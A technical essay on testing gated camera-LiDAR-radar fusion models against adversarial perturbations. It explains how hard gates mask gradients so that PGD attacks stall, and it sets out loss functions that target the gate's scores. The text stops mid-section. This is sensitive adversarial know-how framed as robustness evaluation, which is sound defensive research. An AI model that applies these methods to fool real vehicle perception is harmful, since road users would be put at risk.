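# Testing gated sensor fusion against attackers who target the gate, and why hard gates can look more robust than they are

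## What a gated-fusion defense claims and what the attacker may do

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, such as where the nearby cars are or what a person in a video is doing. In self-driving vehicles, the usual example, a camera gives rich colour images but does badly in the dark. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with precise distances, and radar keeps working in fog and rain but at a much coarser resolution. The input from one sensor is called a *stream*. In a *gated-fusion* model, a small network called the *gate* computes how much each stream should count for every input. Engineers built gates to cope with bad weather and broken sensors, and some now also offer them as a defense against deliberate attack. If somebody has tampered with the camera image, the gate should reduce the camera's weight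 and rely on the LiDAR instead.

### Streams, branches and the gate

Fusion designs differ in where they combine the sensor streams. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes early and late fusion as the two ends of the range. Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data, for instance by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image. Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor and merges their detections, for instance by pairing a LiDAR box with a camera box that overlaps it enough. In middle fusion, each stream passes through its own feature extractor, a network that turns raw readings into numbers useful for the task, and later layers combine these features. These terms are used loosely, and *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls a detector "late" when it joins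 camera and LiDAR features just before its final layers. Gates are mostly found in middle or late designs, because a gate needs separate quantities to weigh.

Those quantities come from *branches*, sub-networks that much of the literature calls experts. Write x = (x₁, …, xₙ) for the n streams, eᵢ(x) for the output of branch i, and wᵢ(x) for the weight that the gate assigns to it. The fused output is

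F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) eᵢ(x)

F may be the final prediction or a feature map that later layers turn into a prediction. Unlike the weights in a plain average, these weights change with x.

A *soft gate* has continuous weights. It computes a raw score sᵢ(x) for each branch and usually applies a softmax, wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so the weights are positive and sum to one. *MMSense* (2025) weighs image, radar and LiDAR features this way. *SEF-MAP* (2026), a model that draws road maps, does so separately for each map cell, after lowering the score of any branch whose own uncertainty estimate is high. Other models use a sigmoid for each weight instead. *3D-CVF* (2020), a camera-LiDAR detector, multiplies the camera features by one sigmoid map and the LiDAR features by another, so the two weights need not sum to one and can both be high or low.

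A *hard gate* selects or drops whole branches. Under top-k selection, the k branches with the highest scores keep their weights, usually rescaled to sum to one, and all others get exactly zero. Under a threshold, wᵢ is zero whenever sᵢ falls below a fixed value τ. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a driving network with three cameras and one LiDAR whose gate picks a single camera. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes top-k routing in models that fuse several kinds of sensor data. Hard selection saves computation. It also looks attractive for security, because a softmax weight never quite reaches zero. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) states that a weight of zero completely removes a failing sensor's interference.

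That claim holds only if the branch is the stream's sole route to the output, and often it isn't. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) presents a detector for cars that mixes two branches as αA + (1−α)B. Both branches place camera images on a map of the ground, but only A uses LiDAR geometry to do so. Setting α to zero removes that LiDAR guidance, but the raw LiDAR features still enter a later fusion block with its own gate. Zhang and colleagues describe α as a mixing coefficient tuned for detection, and say it is neither a calibrated estimate of sensor reliability nor a cap on the LiDAR's influence.

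A tester also has to know which streams feed the gate. Zhang and colleagues compute α from LiDAR features alone, so an attacker who perturbs the LiDAR also perturbs the measurement meant to expose the damage, while one who perturbs only the camera cannot change α. In *3D-CVF*, both weight maps depend on both streams, so perturbing either stream can change either map.

### Adversarial perturbations and the search for them

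An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that is small by some agreed measure but makes the model wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes the condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ the altered input, D the measure of distance and ε the *perturbation budget*. For images, the most common choice of D is the ℓ∞ norm, under which no pixel may change by more than ε. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) extends the definition to any sensor and also requires the altered signal to be a legitimate one for that sensor.

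Finding such a change is an optimisation problem. Let y be the right answer and L a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes L(F(x+δ), y) as large as possible. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard method, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its ℓ∞ form as

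x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

Each step starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel makes the output worse. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step η. The projection Π then clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and, in practice, to the valid range. The attacker repeats this tens or hundreds of times, often from several random starting points.

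It is harder to say how much a failed PGD attack proves. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from two small benchmarks, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the final losses for each image were very close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary image classifiers, and even for those, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. A hard gate adds another cause of failure, gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs exist but the model's gradients do not help find them.

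*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A tester can try only some of these perturbations, and an input that survives them may still fall to another, so any measured figure is an upper estimate. Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 published image classifiers. In all but two cases they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

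When a tester runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input and then averaging over inputs. Suppose two attacks each break three inputs out of ten, with no overlap. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but only 40% against an attacker who can choose between them for each input. This method is harder to apply to object detectors, because their usual score, mean average precision, pools detections over a whole dataset and has no obvious value for a single input. For a detector, the tester has to decide in advance how the strongest perturbation for each scene will count toward the pooled score.

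### The single-source attack and the reply to it

A *single-source attack* perturbs one stream and leaves the others clean. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define it for stream i as

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max L(F(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the streams except i. The definition is generous to the attacker in one respect that is easy to miss: the maximisation uses x₋ᵢ, so whoever designs the camera perturbation already has the LiDAR reading for the same moment.

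The defender hopes that redundancy will protect the model. If camera and LiDAR both show a truck ahead and one goes wrong, the other should make up for it. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) uses a small linear model to show why this does not happen by itself. The answer y depends on something only the first sensor records, something only the second records, and a shared quantity z₃ that both record, with true coefficient β₃. A model that reads both sensors may put a weight g₁ on the first copy of z₃ and g₂ on the second. Any pair with g₁ + g₂ = β₃ fits clean data perfectly, so clean training data give no reason to prefer one split over another. If nearly all the weight lands on the second copy, noise in the second sensor passes almost undiminished into the answer, although the first sensor holds the same information intact.

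Kim and Ghosh then solve for the split that does best against random noise in the worse of the two sensors. When the two private quantities matter equally, the solution is an equal split, which still lets through half of any error in one copy of z₃. Fixed weights can do no better, since they are the same whether a sensor is clean or corrupted. The argument for a gate is that it can, in principle, put all the weight on the clean copy.

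A gate is also meant to outperform simple voting. Averaging the outputs of one model per stream is a vote in which one extreme score can outweigh the others. If two clean streams each favour "truck" by 3 points and the corrupted one favours "empty road" by 10, the total favours "empty road" by 4. Yang and colleagues tested a model that recognises kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound. With averaged outputs and no gate, its accuracy fell from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever of the three streams they attacked. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that ungated camera-LiDAR detectors usually withstood an attack on one sensor better than detectors that used only that sensor. The two studies used different tasks and attack budgets, and neither result supports a general rule.

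Yang and colleagues try to identify the corrupted stream. Their gate, which they call an odd-one-out network, compares the features of the n streams and outputs n+1 probabilities, one for each stream being inconsistent with the rest and one for all of them being clean. Each probability weights a matching fusion branch. Branch i fuses every stream except i, and the last branch fuses them all. A large weight on branch i therefore reduces the influence of stream i, although the notation may suggest the opposite.

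Comparison of this kind needs a majority. With three streams, two that agree can isolate the third. With two, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which stream is at fault, so the gate must rely on some other sign of damage. Yang and colleagues limit their method to three or more streams. Two-stream gates, such as the one in Zhang and colleagues' detector, learn other signs. That detector was trained on data in which a quarter of the samples had an empty point cloud and another quarter had blank images. Such training prepares a gate to recognise missing data, but tests on dead sensors or bad weather are weak evidence that it can recognise a reading that is present, plausible and slightly wrong. Carlini and colleagues explain that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker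 searches for it deliberately.

### What the tester must fix before attacking

Which stream the attacker may touch comes first. Results for each stream separately are informative, but a defender rarely gets to choose where the attack will land. Kim and Ghosh build this into their training loss, which takes the maximum over streams. The counterpart in a test is to count an input as robust only if it survives an attack on the camera, then one on the LiDAR, and so on. Wang and colleagues write the general problem with a set I of attacked sensors, a budget εᵢ for each and a mask mᵢ that limits where the change may fall:

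maximise L(F(…, xᵢ + mᵢ·δᵢ, …), y), with ‖δᵢ‖ₚ ≤ εᵢ for i in I and δᵢ = 0 otherwise

The budgets need to be separate because the units differ. Wang and colleagues measure camera changes in pixel intensity and LiDAR changes in metres of point movement. Neither unit converts into the other, so a claim that the camera is the weaker stream means little without results over a range of budgets for both.

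A single physical action may also corrupt two streams at once. Khan and colleagues cite objects built to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar together, and LiDAR spoofing that keeps the false object consistent with the camera's view, so a consistency check would miss it. They note that papers on single-sensor attacks often recommend fusion as a defense without evidence that it works. Streams may share hardware as well. In the driving test of Yang and colleagues, the three streams are a colour image, a LiDAR depth map and a depth map computed from stereo cameras. Perturbing the colour image alone is a well-defined digital experiment, but a sticker on a real car would appear in the stereo pair too, and the two corrupted streams would outnumber the clean one.

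A digital attack changes the recorded data, and a physical one changes the scene or shines something at the sensor. Modas and colleagues point out that a digital attack requires access to the vehicle's own system. Most tests are still digital because they are cheap and repeatable, and some imitate physical limits. Wang and colleagues, for example, use the mask to confine changes to the boxes around cars. A digital LiDAR attack can move points in space, as Wang and colleagues do, and then compute the depth map from the resulting point cloud. It can also perturb the depth map directly, but this may produce a map that no set of laser returns would give. Carlini and colleagues sensibly argue that passing a norm-bounded test does not establish safety against realistic attacks, but failing one almost certainly means failing against those attacks too.

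The last choice is what the attacker knows. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole model and its parameters, while a *black-box* attacker can only observe outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues hold that defenders must assume an attacker who knows how the defense works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle, and that resisting an attacker unaware of the defense is a bare minimum. For gated fusion, the attacker therefore has the gate's weights, thresholds and selection rule, and computes the attack against the whole model with the gate in place. Keeping the fusion step secret may not protect much anyway. Yang and colleagues report that perturbations computed on a single-stream model also fooled ordinary fusion models containing that stream, even though the attacker did not know how the streams were combined or what the other sensors had recorded.

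### The oracle as a yardstick

A gate can't be expected to recover information that only the corrupted stream carried, so clean accuracy is the wrong standard for a model under attack. The usual substitute is an *oracle*, a model trained and tested without the attacked stream, which represents a gate that always excludes the right stream. Yang and colleagues train one for each stream. When the colour image is attacked, their oracle for car detection reaches an average precision of 90.4, against 93.5 for a standard fusion model on clean data. For kitchen activities, the corresponding accuracies are 21.9% and 30.2%. A gated model that scored 20% under attack would therefore be close to the oracle on kitchen activities but far below it on car detection.

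The oracle is only an empirical ceiling, because it is a separately trained network whose score depends partly on chance in training. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, on cyclists with the LiDAR depth map under attack, the gated model scored 85.8 and the oracle 85.3. An excess that small is unremarkable, but a large one needs explaining, since either the model still draws correct information from the attacked stream or the attack was too weak to corrupt it.

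With two streams, the oracle is a single-sensor model, and the upper bound it sets can be low. The detectors of Wang and colleagues reached a mean average precision of 0.361 on clean driving scenes with early fusion, 0.322 with the camera alone and 0.238 with LiDAR alone. On those figures, a gate that responded perfectly to a ruined camera image by switching to LiDAR would still lose about a third of the early-fusion score.

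## How a hard gate hides the gradient from an attack

PGD moves the attacked stream only in directions given by the gradient, so a PGD test of a gated model is limited by the gradient that passes back through the gate. That gradient has two parts, one through the branches and one through the gate weights. A hard gate removes most or all of the part through the weights, and often removes the part through the branches too. The attack program still runs to the end and reports a robust accuracy, with no warning that the gradient is missing.

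### The content term and the gate term

Applying the product rule to F(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) eᵢ(x) gives

∇F = Σᵢ wᵢ ∇eᵢ + Σᵢ eᵢ ∇wᵢ

The *content term*, Σᵢ wᵢ∇eᵢ, is the change in the fused output when a perturbation alters the branch outputs but not the weights. The *gate term*, Σᵢ eᵢ∇wᵢ, is the change when it alters the weights but not the branch outputs. An attacker needs both, because wrong content does no harm if the gate gives it zero weight.

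If the weights sum to one for every input, their gradients sum to zero, since a constant has no slope. Subtracting F·Σᵢ∇wᵢ from the gate term therefore changes nothing, and leaves

Σᵢ eᵢ ∇wᵢ = Σᵢ (eᵢ − F) ∇wᵢ

Moving weight between branches changes the fused score only to the extent that the branches disagree. With two branches, the gate term reduces to (e₁ − e₂)∇w₁. If the camera branch scores "truck" at 4.0 and the LiDAR branch scores it at 3.9, shifting a tenth of the weight between them changes the fused score by 0.01, however easily the attacker can move the gate.

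For a softmax gate, the weights have gradient ∇wᵢ = wᵢ(∇sᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ∇sⱼ), and substituting this turns the gate term into Σᵢ wᵢ(eᵢ − F)∇sᵢ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to F, each branch contributes wᵢ⟨g, eᵢ − F⟩∇sᵢ to the loss gradient through the gate, where the angle brackets denote an inner product. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) derives this expression for language models that mix the outputs of earlier layers, and *FlexAct* (2026) proves the matching formula for the gradient with respect to the scores. Neither deals with sensors, but the algebra requires only softmax weights.

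An attack on a soft gate therefore tends to begin with almost no gate term, because the branches usually agree on a clean input that the model handles well. PGD mostly follows the content term at this stage. Once the attacked branch has drifted toward a wrong answer, ⟨g, eᵢ − F⟩ becomes positive for that branch, and the gradient starts to favour perturbations that raise its gate score, even though the attack objective has no explicit term for this.

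The subtraction fails when the weights don't have to sum to one, as with the separate sigmoid maps in *3D-CVF*. If all branches there output the same e, the gate term is e·∇(Σᵢwᵢ), so the attacker can still scale the fused features up or down.

### What comes back through each kind of gate

The table gives the gate term for the common designs. A *boundary* is a set of inputs at which the selection changes.

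| Gate | Gate term away from a boundary | At a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (softmax) | Σ wᵢ(eᵢ − F)∇sᵢ over all branches | There is none |
| Soft but saturated | Same formula, with tiny values that may round to zero | There is none, though the weight curve is almost a step |
| Top-k, weights renormalized | Same formula over the chosen branches; exactly zero for all other scores | Undefined; F jumps |
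| Top-1, weight renormalized to 1 | Exactly zero | Undefined; F switches to another branch |
| Threshold, weights 0 or 1 | Exactly zero | Undefined; F gains or loses a whole branch |
| Threshold, survivors renormalized | Same as top-k, over the survivors | Undefined; F jumps |

A soft gate lets an attacker differentiate through the whole model. *Divided We Fall* (2025), which defends image classifiers with a soft-gated mixture of experts, relies on this to argue that its results are free of gradient masking. Its attacks run through all the experts, the gating network and the final loss, so routing does not block the gradient. It also argues that robust accuracy falls steadily as ε and the number of PGD steps grow, which is weaker evidence. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested an image classifier trained with the Feature Scatter method. Its accuracy under PGD also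 fell steadily, from 67.5% at ε = 8/255 to 61.5% at 16/255 and zero with no limit on the change. But under Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, its accuracy at 8/255 was only 39.0%.

A soft gate saturates when one score is so far ahead that its weight is nearly one. The derivative of a two-way softmax weight with respect to the score gap is w(1 − w), which is about 0.00005 at a gap of 10 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a gap of 20. The effect on the attack depends on which stream the attacker controls. If the gate gives the attacked stream almost no weight, the content and gate terms of the gradient shrink by about the same factor, and the sign function in PGD restores the step to full size as long as the numbers have not rounded to zero. If the gate gives the attacked stream almost all the weight, the content term stays much larger than the gate term, so the sign of each pixel's gradient depends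 on the content term alone. PGD then has no useful signal that its changes are pushing the score toward the point where the gate will drop the stream.

Top-k selection determines which branches to use and how to divide the weight among them. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the derivative along these lines for mixture-of-experts language models. Its weighting path is an ordinary softmax derivative inside the chosen set. Its membership path contains the derivative of an indicator that equals one for the chosen set and zero for every other set. This indicator stays constant until two scores swap rank, then jumps. Conventional training drops the membership path, and the fine-tuning method in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise sums the router's gradient over only the selected experts. An attacker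 who reuses such code also drops the membership path. At almost every input this leaves the gradient unchanged, because the indicator's derivative is zero there, but the gradient gives the attacker no sign of the jump a short distance away.

Some models apply the softmax to all branches first and then keep the top k without rescaling. In such a gate, even the scores of unselected branches have a nonzero gradient, which can falsely reassure a tester. *SAS* (2026), a paper on sparse attention in language models, shows that an unselected block's own weight has a gradient of exactly zero, and that its score receives a gradient only through the softmax denominator. In the notation used here, that gradient is −wₘ⟨g, F⟩ for an unselected branch m. It measures the effect of a higher sₘ shrinking the weights of the chosen branches. Because the branch's output eₘ does not appear in it, it carries no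 information about what branch m would contribute if the gate selected it.

In the extreme case, top-1 selection, renormalization makes the winner's weight exactly 1, so F is the winner's output and the gradient has no gate term. Without renormalization, F is wᵢeᵢ and a gate term remains, but it only rescales the winner's output. If F is the final vector of class scores, multiplying it by a positive number can't change which class comes first, so PGD may use its perturbation budget to lower the model's confidence.

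The size of the jump at a boundary also depends on how much the branches disagree. When branch b replaces branch a in a renormalized top-k set, their scores are equal, so b takes the weight w that a had and F jumps by w(e_b − e_a). Because a was the lowest-ranked branch in the set, w is at most 1/k. A smaller k therefore allows larger jumps, and under top-1 the output switches entirely from e_a to e_b.

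### Three reasons for a missing gate gradient

A gate's computed gradient can be zero for three different reasons. First, the code may break the chain of recorded operations that automatic differentiation follows from the loss back to the input. This happens when a programmer detaches a tensor, computes the gate in a block that records no gradients, or converts a value to another library and back. The software then returns zero even if the gate is a smooth function with a useful slope. Second, the gate may be a piecewise-constant function, such as a top-k mask or a threshold, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, so repairing the code will not change the result. Third, the gate may be saturated, with a true derivative that is nonzero but too small to matter or too small for the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid output w rounds to exactly 1 at a score of 20, and a derivative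 computed as w(1 − w) is then exactly zero.

A numerical check can distinguish these causes of a zero gradient. The tester moves the stream by a small amount, recomputes the scores and weights, and compares the change with the one automatic differentiation predicts. If the weights move clearly but the reported gradient is zero, the code has broken the chain of derivatives. If the scores move normally while the weights stay exactly the same, the cause is either a hard selection or saturation. Printing the weights usually shows which, because a hard gate gives the same zeros and ones in any number format, whereas a saturated softmax or sigmoid gives a value very near 0 or 1 that starts to move again in 64-bit arithmetic.

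*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) reports an experiment in which a code path and a piecewise-constant function together blocked the gradient. In a small language model with 31 million parameters, a gate scored the positions in the text that each word could attend to and kept the top 64 of 512. The implementation wrote the positions of the top scores into a fresh mask and applied the mask to the attention scores, so there was no path from the loss back to the gate, but training still ran to completion. The experiment compared nominally learned gates, whose parameters training was supposed to update, with gates whose random parameters stayed frozen. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, was 71.22 for the nominally learned gates and 71.24 for the frozen random ones.

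The near-tie alone wouldn't prove that the gradient was missing, because Aquino-Michaels also trained differentiable soft gates, which did receive a gradient, and they beat random gates only slightly, with a perplexity of 48.73 against 49.83. His explanation is that the rest of the model, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the gate, adapts to whatever mask it gets. When he froze the rest of the model and trained only the gates, perplexity fell from 46.86 to 37.29, so the gate could learn when it had a gradient and a stable target. The firm evidence for a blocked gradient is therefore the derivative of the mask and the chain of operations in the code, and the two near-tied perplexities are consistent with it. The experiment concerns gradients with respect to the gate's parameters while training a language model. An attack on a fusion model needs the gradient with respect to the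 input, but that gradient must also pass through the gate scores, where the same code would block it.

Saturation can also occur outside the gate. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary image classifiers, with no added defense, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, and some robustness remained even when the attacker could change the image without limit. Numerical instability had made the backpropagated gradients come out as zero, and a different attack loss overcame the problem. In a gated model, a zero in g makes both the content term and the gate term zero, whatever the type of gate. Before blaming the gate for a zero input gradient, a tester should confirm that the gradient of the loss with respect to F is nonzero.

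### One gate at the fusion stage, or selection at every layer

A hard gate at the fusion stage creates few kinds of jump because it has few possible selections. A top-1 gate over three branches, for example, has only three. For inputs that share a selection, the model is an ordinary differentiable network made of the chosen branches, and its gradient is correct and useful for attacking those branches. The gradient misses only the effect of switching to a different selection.

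The distance to the gate's decision boundary can be estimated from the margin m between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, and treating the scores as locally linear, the attacker reaches the boundary after changing each pixel by about m / ‖∇m‖₁, where the gradient is taken over the attacked stream only. If this is well below ε, the gate is probably within reach. The scores come out of a differentiable network just before the selection step, so the gradient that PGD needs exists inside the model. Remedies such as BPDA work by replacing the selection with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

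Selection inside every layer produces a very different landscape. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, keep only the largest activations of each whole layer, aiming to make the gradient useless to an attacker. If a layer has 1,000 units and keeps 100, more than 10¹³⁹ selections are possible. They show that, in layers with randomly drawn weights, the perturbation needed to change the active set shrinks as the layer gets wider. Like an ordinary network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, their network consists of linear pieces, but its pieces don't meet at their edges. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the scores of one such image classifier along a random direction and found plateaus separated by sudden flips, all within a change of 0.1% of the input.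 A gradient computed on a plateau that narrow is almost no help in predicting the scores where a full PGD step will land.

With dense jumps, the gradients that the software returns are poor guides for an attack nearly everywhere, even if the attacker ignores the selection. With one fusion gate, the gradients are useful for attacking the branches but give no information about how to change the gate's selection. Designs that gate each cell of a map separately fall somewhere between, because every cell adds its own boundaries but each jump affects only a small part of the fused map.

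### How PGD stalls

Suppose a camera-LiDAR model has one branch per stream and a top-1 gate that reads both streams, and an attacker perturbs the camera image. If the gate selects the LiDAR branch on the clean input, then F = e_LiDAR, no camera pixel affects F at any nearby input, and the gradient over the whole camera image is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the image never changes, regardless of the number of steps or the step size. A random start helps only if the noise happens to flip the gate. The attacker might be able to raise the camera's score until the gate selects the camera branch and then exploit that branch, but the zero gradient gives no direction for doing so, and the test records the input as robust.

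If the gate selects the camera instead, PGD at first follows the content term and makes the camera branch steadily worse. The same changes may make the image look abnormal to the gate and lower its score with every step, but PGD does not correct for this because the gate term is zero. When the camera's score drops below the LiDAR's, the gate switches to the clean LiDAR branch and the loss falls back. The gradient over the camera is now zero, so the attack is stuck. A tester who evaluates only the final image counts a success for the defense, even if an image from a few steps earlier had fooled the model.

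The leave-one-out arrangement of Yang and colleagues would behave the same way if its gate were hard. When a top-1 gate correctly identifies the attacked stream, it selects the branch that does not use that stream, so both the content and gate terms of the gradient vanish. With a soft gate, the other branches keep some weight, so some gradient remains.

A tester can see an all-zero gradient in the logs. If the code skips an unselected branch, the attacked stream may not appear in the recorded computation at all, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library, either raises an error or returns no gradient, depending on how the tester requests it. If the code multiplies the branch by zero, the result is a normal-looking array of zeros. A gradient that is only partly missing is harder to notice. In Zhang and colleagues' detector, the raw LiDAR features also enter a later fusion block, so the LiDAR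 gradient would still be nonzero if the earlier gate were made hard. PGD would run and the loss would rise, but the gradient would lack the part needed to move the earlier gate.

Video classification provides some direct evidence that plain PGD understates the weakness of a routed model. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) attacked an adversarially trained model whose router sends each video to one expert. A conventional PGD attack on the router left robust accuracy above 42%. A stronger attack, which also steered the video toward the expert with the lowest confidence, improved on the conventional attack by nearly 24%. The gap can't be attributed to a blocked gradient alone, because the stronger attack also treats time differently and the conventional attack already targeted the router. But the result does show that the choice of expert is a weakness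 that an attack can miss.

### Where hard gates fit among masked gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define *obfuscated gradients* as gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes, as opposed to masking that a network learns in training. They divide it into three types. *Shattered gradients* are nonexistent or incorrect because of a non-differentiable operation, numerical instability or a similar fault. *Stochastic gradients* arise when the model uses randomness at test time, so a gradient from one run is a poor estimate of the average. *Vanishing and exploding gradients* usually come from defenses that feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times, which amounts to an extremely deep network.

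Hard selection and detached code both produce shattered gradients. Athalye and colleagues note that designers can cause these unintentionally, which fits fusion models, since they often use hard gates to save computation. Saturation is harder to classify. It makes the gradient vanish, but through one flat function rather than a long chain of evaluations, and once the values round to zero, it matches the numerical instability they list under shattered gradients. The label matters less to a tester than the remedy, and a saturated gate needs a different remedy from a top-k mask.

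A gate counts as stochastic only if it is random at inference. Many routers add noise or sample their selections only during training. The method of Zhao and colleagues, for example, samples a set of experts in training but takes the most probable set at inference, so repeated runs on the same input give the same selection. The tester has to make sure the model is in inference mode, because an attack computed against training-time noise targets a different model from the one in use.

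The closest well-studied equivalent of a threshold gate is thermometer encoding, an input encoding for image classifiers. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros recording which thresholds the value exceeds. Athalye and colleagues examined an adversarially trained classifier with this encoding, which kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack designed for these discrete inputs. Adversarial images computed on a different model, without access to the encoded one, cut this to 67%. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so the 80% reflected a weak attack. In the same study, seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. All nine came from one conference in 2018 and were built for image classifiers, so the proportion can't be assumed to hold for gated fusion.

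A zero gradient can be accurate rather than masked. The camera has no influence on the mixing coefficient in Zhang and colleagues' detector, so a zero gradient there is correct. Likewise, if no camera perturbation within ε can make a hard gate select the camera branch, and the camera has no other route to the output, the zero gradient is accurate and the gate does block the attack. Gomes draws the general distinction for image classifiers: a robust model has its decision boundary farther from the input, while a masked model's boundary stays close but the gradient points elsewhere. PGD gets a zero gradient whether switching the gate is impossible within ε or would take only a small, well-chosen perturbation, and only an attack that works directly on the gate's scores can distinguish the two cases.

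## Choosing an objective that covers both the gate and the task

An attack on the gate's scores needs a loss that rises as the gate's behavior gets closer to what the attacker wants. That goal depends on the input. If the corrupted camera branch already gives a wrong answer, the goal is to keep the gate selecting it. If another branch is easier to fool, or is wrong even without an attack, the goal is to make the gate switch to that one. If the gate keeps switching branches while PGD optimizes against one of them, the attacker may only want to keep the gate's choice fixed.

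When the gate picks a single branch, one formula covers all of these aims. Let

mₖ(x) = sₖ(x) − max over j≠k of sⱼ(x)

Here mₖ is branch k's score minus the highest score among the other branches, and the gate selects branch k when mₖ is positive. Only the target index k changes between the attacker's aims.

| What the attacker wants | Gate loss to maximise | When it pays off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trust in the corrupted stream | min(mₐ, κ), where branch a uses the attacked stream | Branch a is wrong, or nearly so, and the gate is about to drop it |
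| Switch to a weak branch | min(mₜ, κ), where branch t is the weak one | Branch t is easy to fool or already wrong on this input |
| Leave the choice unchanged | min(m_c, κ), where c is the choice on the clean input | Switches keep interrupting the attack on branch c |

The constant κ is a small safety margin, and the cap stops the loss from rising once the gate favors the target by that margin. For a soft gate, log wₖ can replace mₖ. The tester also has to check whether an index refers to the sensor a branch uses or the one it leaves out. In the leave-one-out model of Yang and colleagues, keeping trust in the camera means keeping weight off the camera's branch.

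A fusion test can easily leave out attacks that make the gate switch to a weak branch. Suppose the camera shows a pedestrian who is too far away for the LiDAR branch to detect. An attacker who controls only the camera can cause a miss without fooling the camera branch, by making the image look corrupted so that the gate drops it and relies on LiDAR. The loss for this attack raises m_LiDAR, which is the opposite of keeping the gate on the corrupted stream, so a test that tries only one of these objectives can miss attacks that use the other.

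### Rejecting an input and reweighting a stream

Much of the method for attacking two things at once comes from work on *detectors*, extra networks that score how adversarial an input looks. The system refuses to answer when the detector flags an input, so the attacker needs a single input that makes the classifier f wrong and keeps the detector's score g below its threshold. The classifier's loss doesn't depend on g, so an attack on the classifier alone can fool it and still get caught. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), a one-step gradient attack cut an image classifier's accuracy to 6%, but the detector separated the attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.994. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random adversarial input a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5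 is guessing.

A gate changes the fusion weights but never rejects an input, so the attacker only needs to make the model's output F(x+δ) wrong. Adding a gate loss can help the search for δ, but minimizing that loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for the attack to succeed.

A detector that rejects inputs and a gate that mixes models can share most of their parts. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) used an adversarial-input detector to set a mixing weight α between two image classifiers, one accurate but fragile and one robust but less accurate. The output is (1−α) times the first one's class probabilities plus α times the second one's. A false alarm lowers accuracy somewhat, whereas a rejecting detector would give no answer. An attacker who evades the mixing network has to fool only the fragile classifier,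 but even one who doesn't may still fool the robust one. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, the model had 85.21% accuracy on clean images and 38.72% at ε = 8/255 under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks.

Bai and colleagues also describe an older method of attacking detectors, which is to treat the classifier and detector as one augmented classifier and attack that. A gated model is already combined in this way, so the techniques developed against detectors carry over to gates. Their success rates don't, because they measure how often an attack avoids being rejected, and a gate never rejects an input.

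### The task loss through the whole model

The simplest objective ignores the gate as a separate target:

maximise L(F(x+δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

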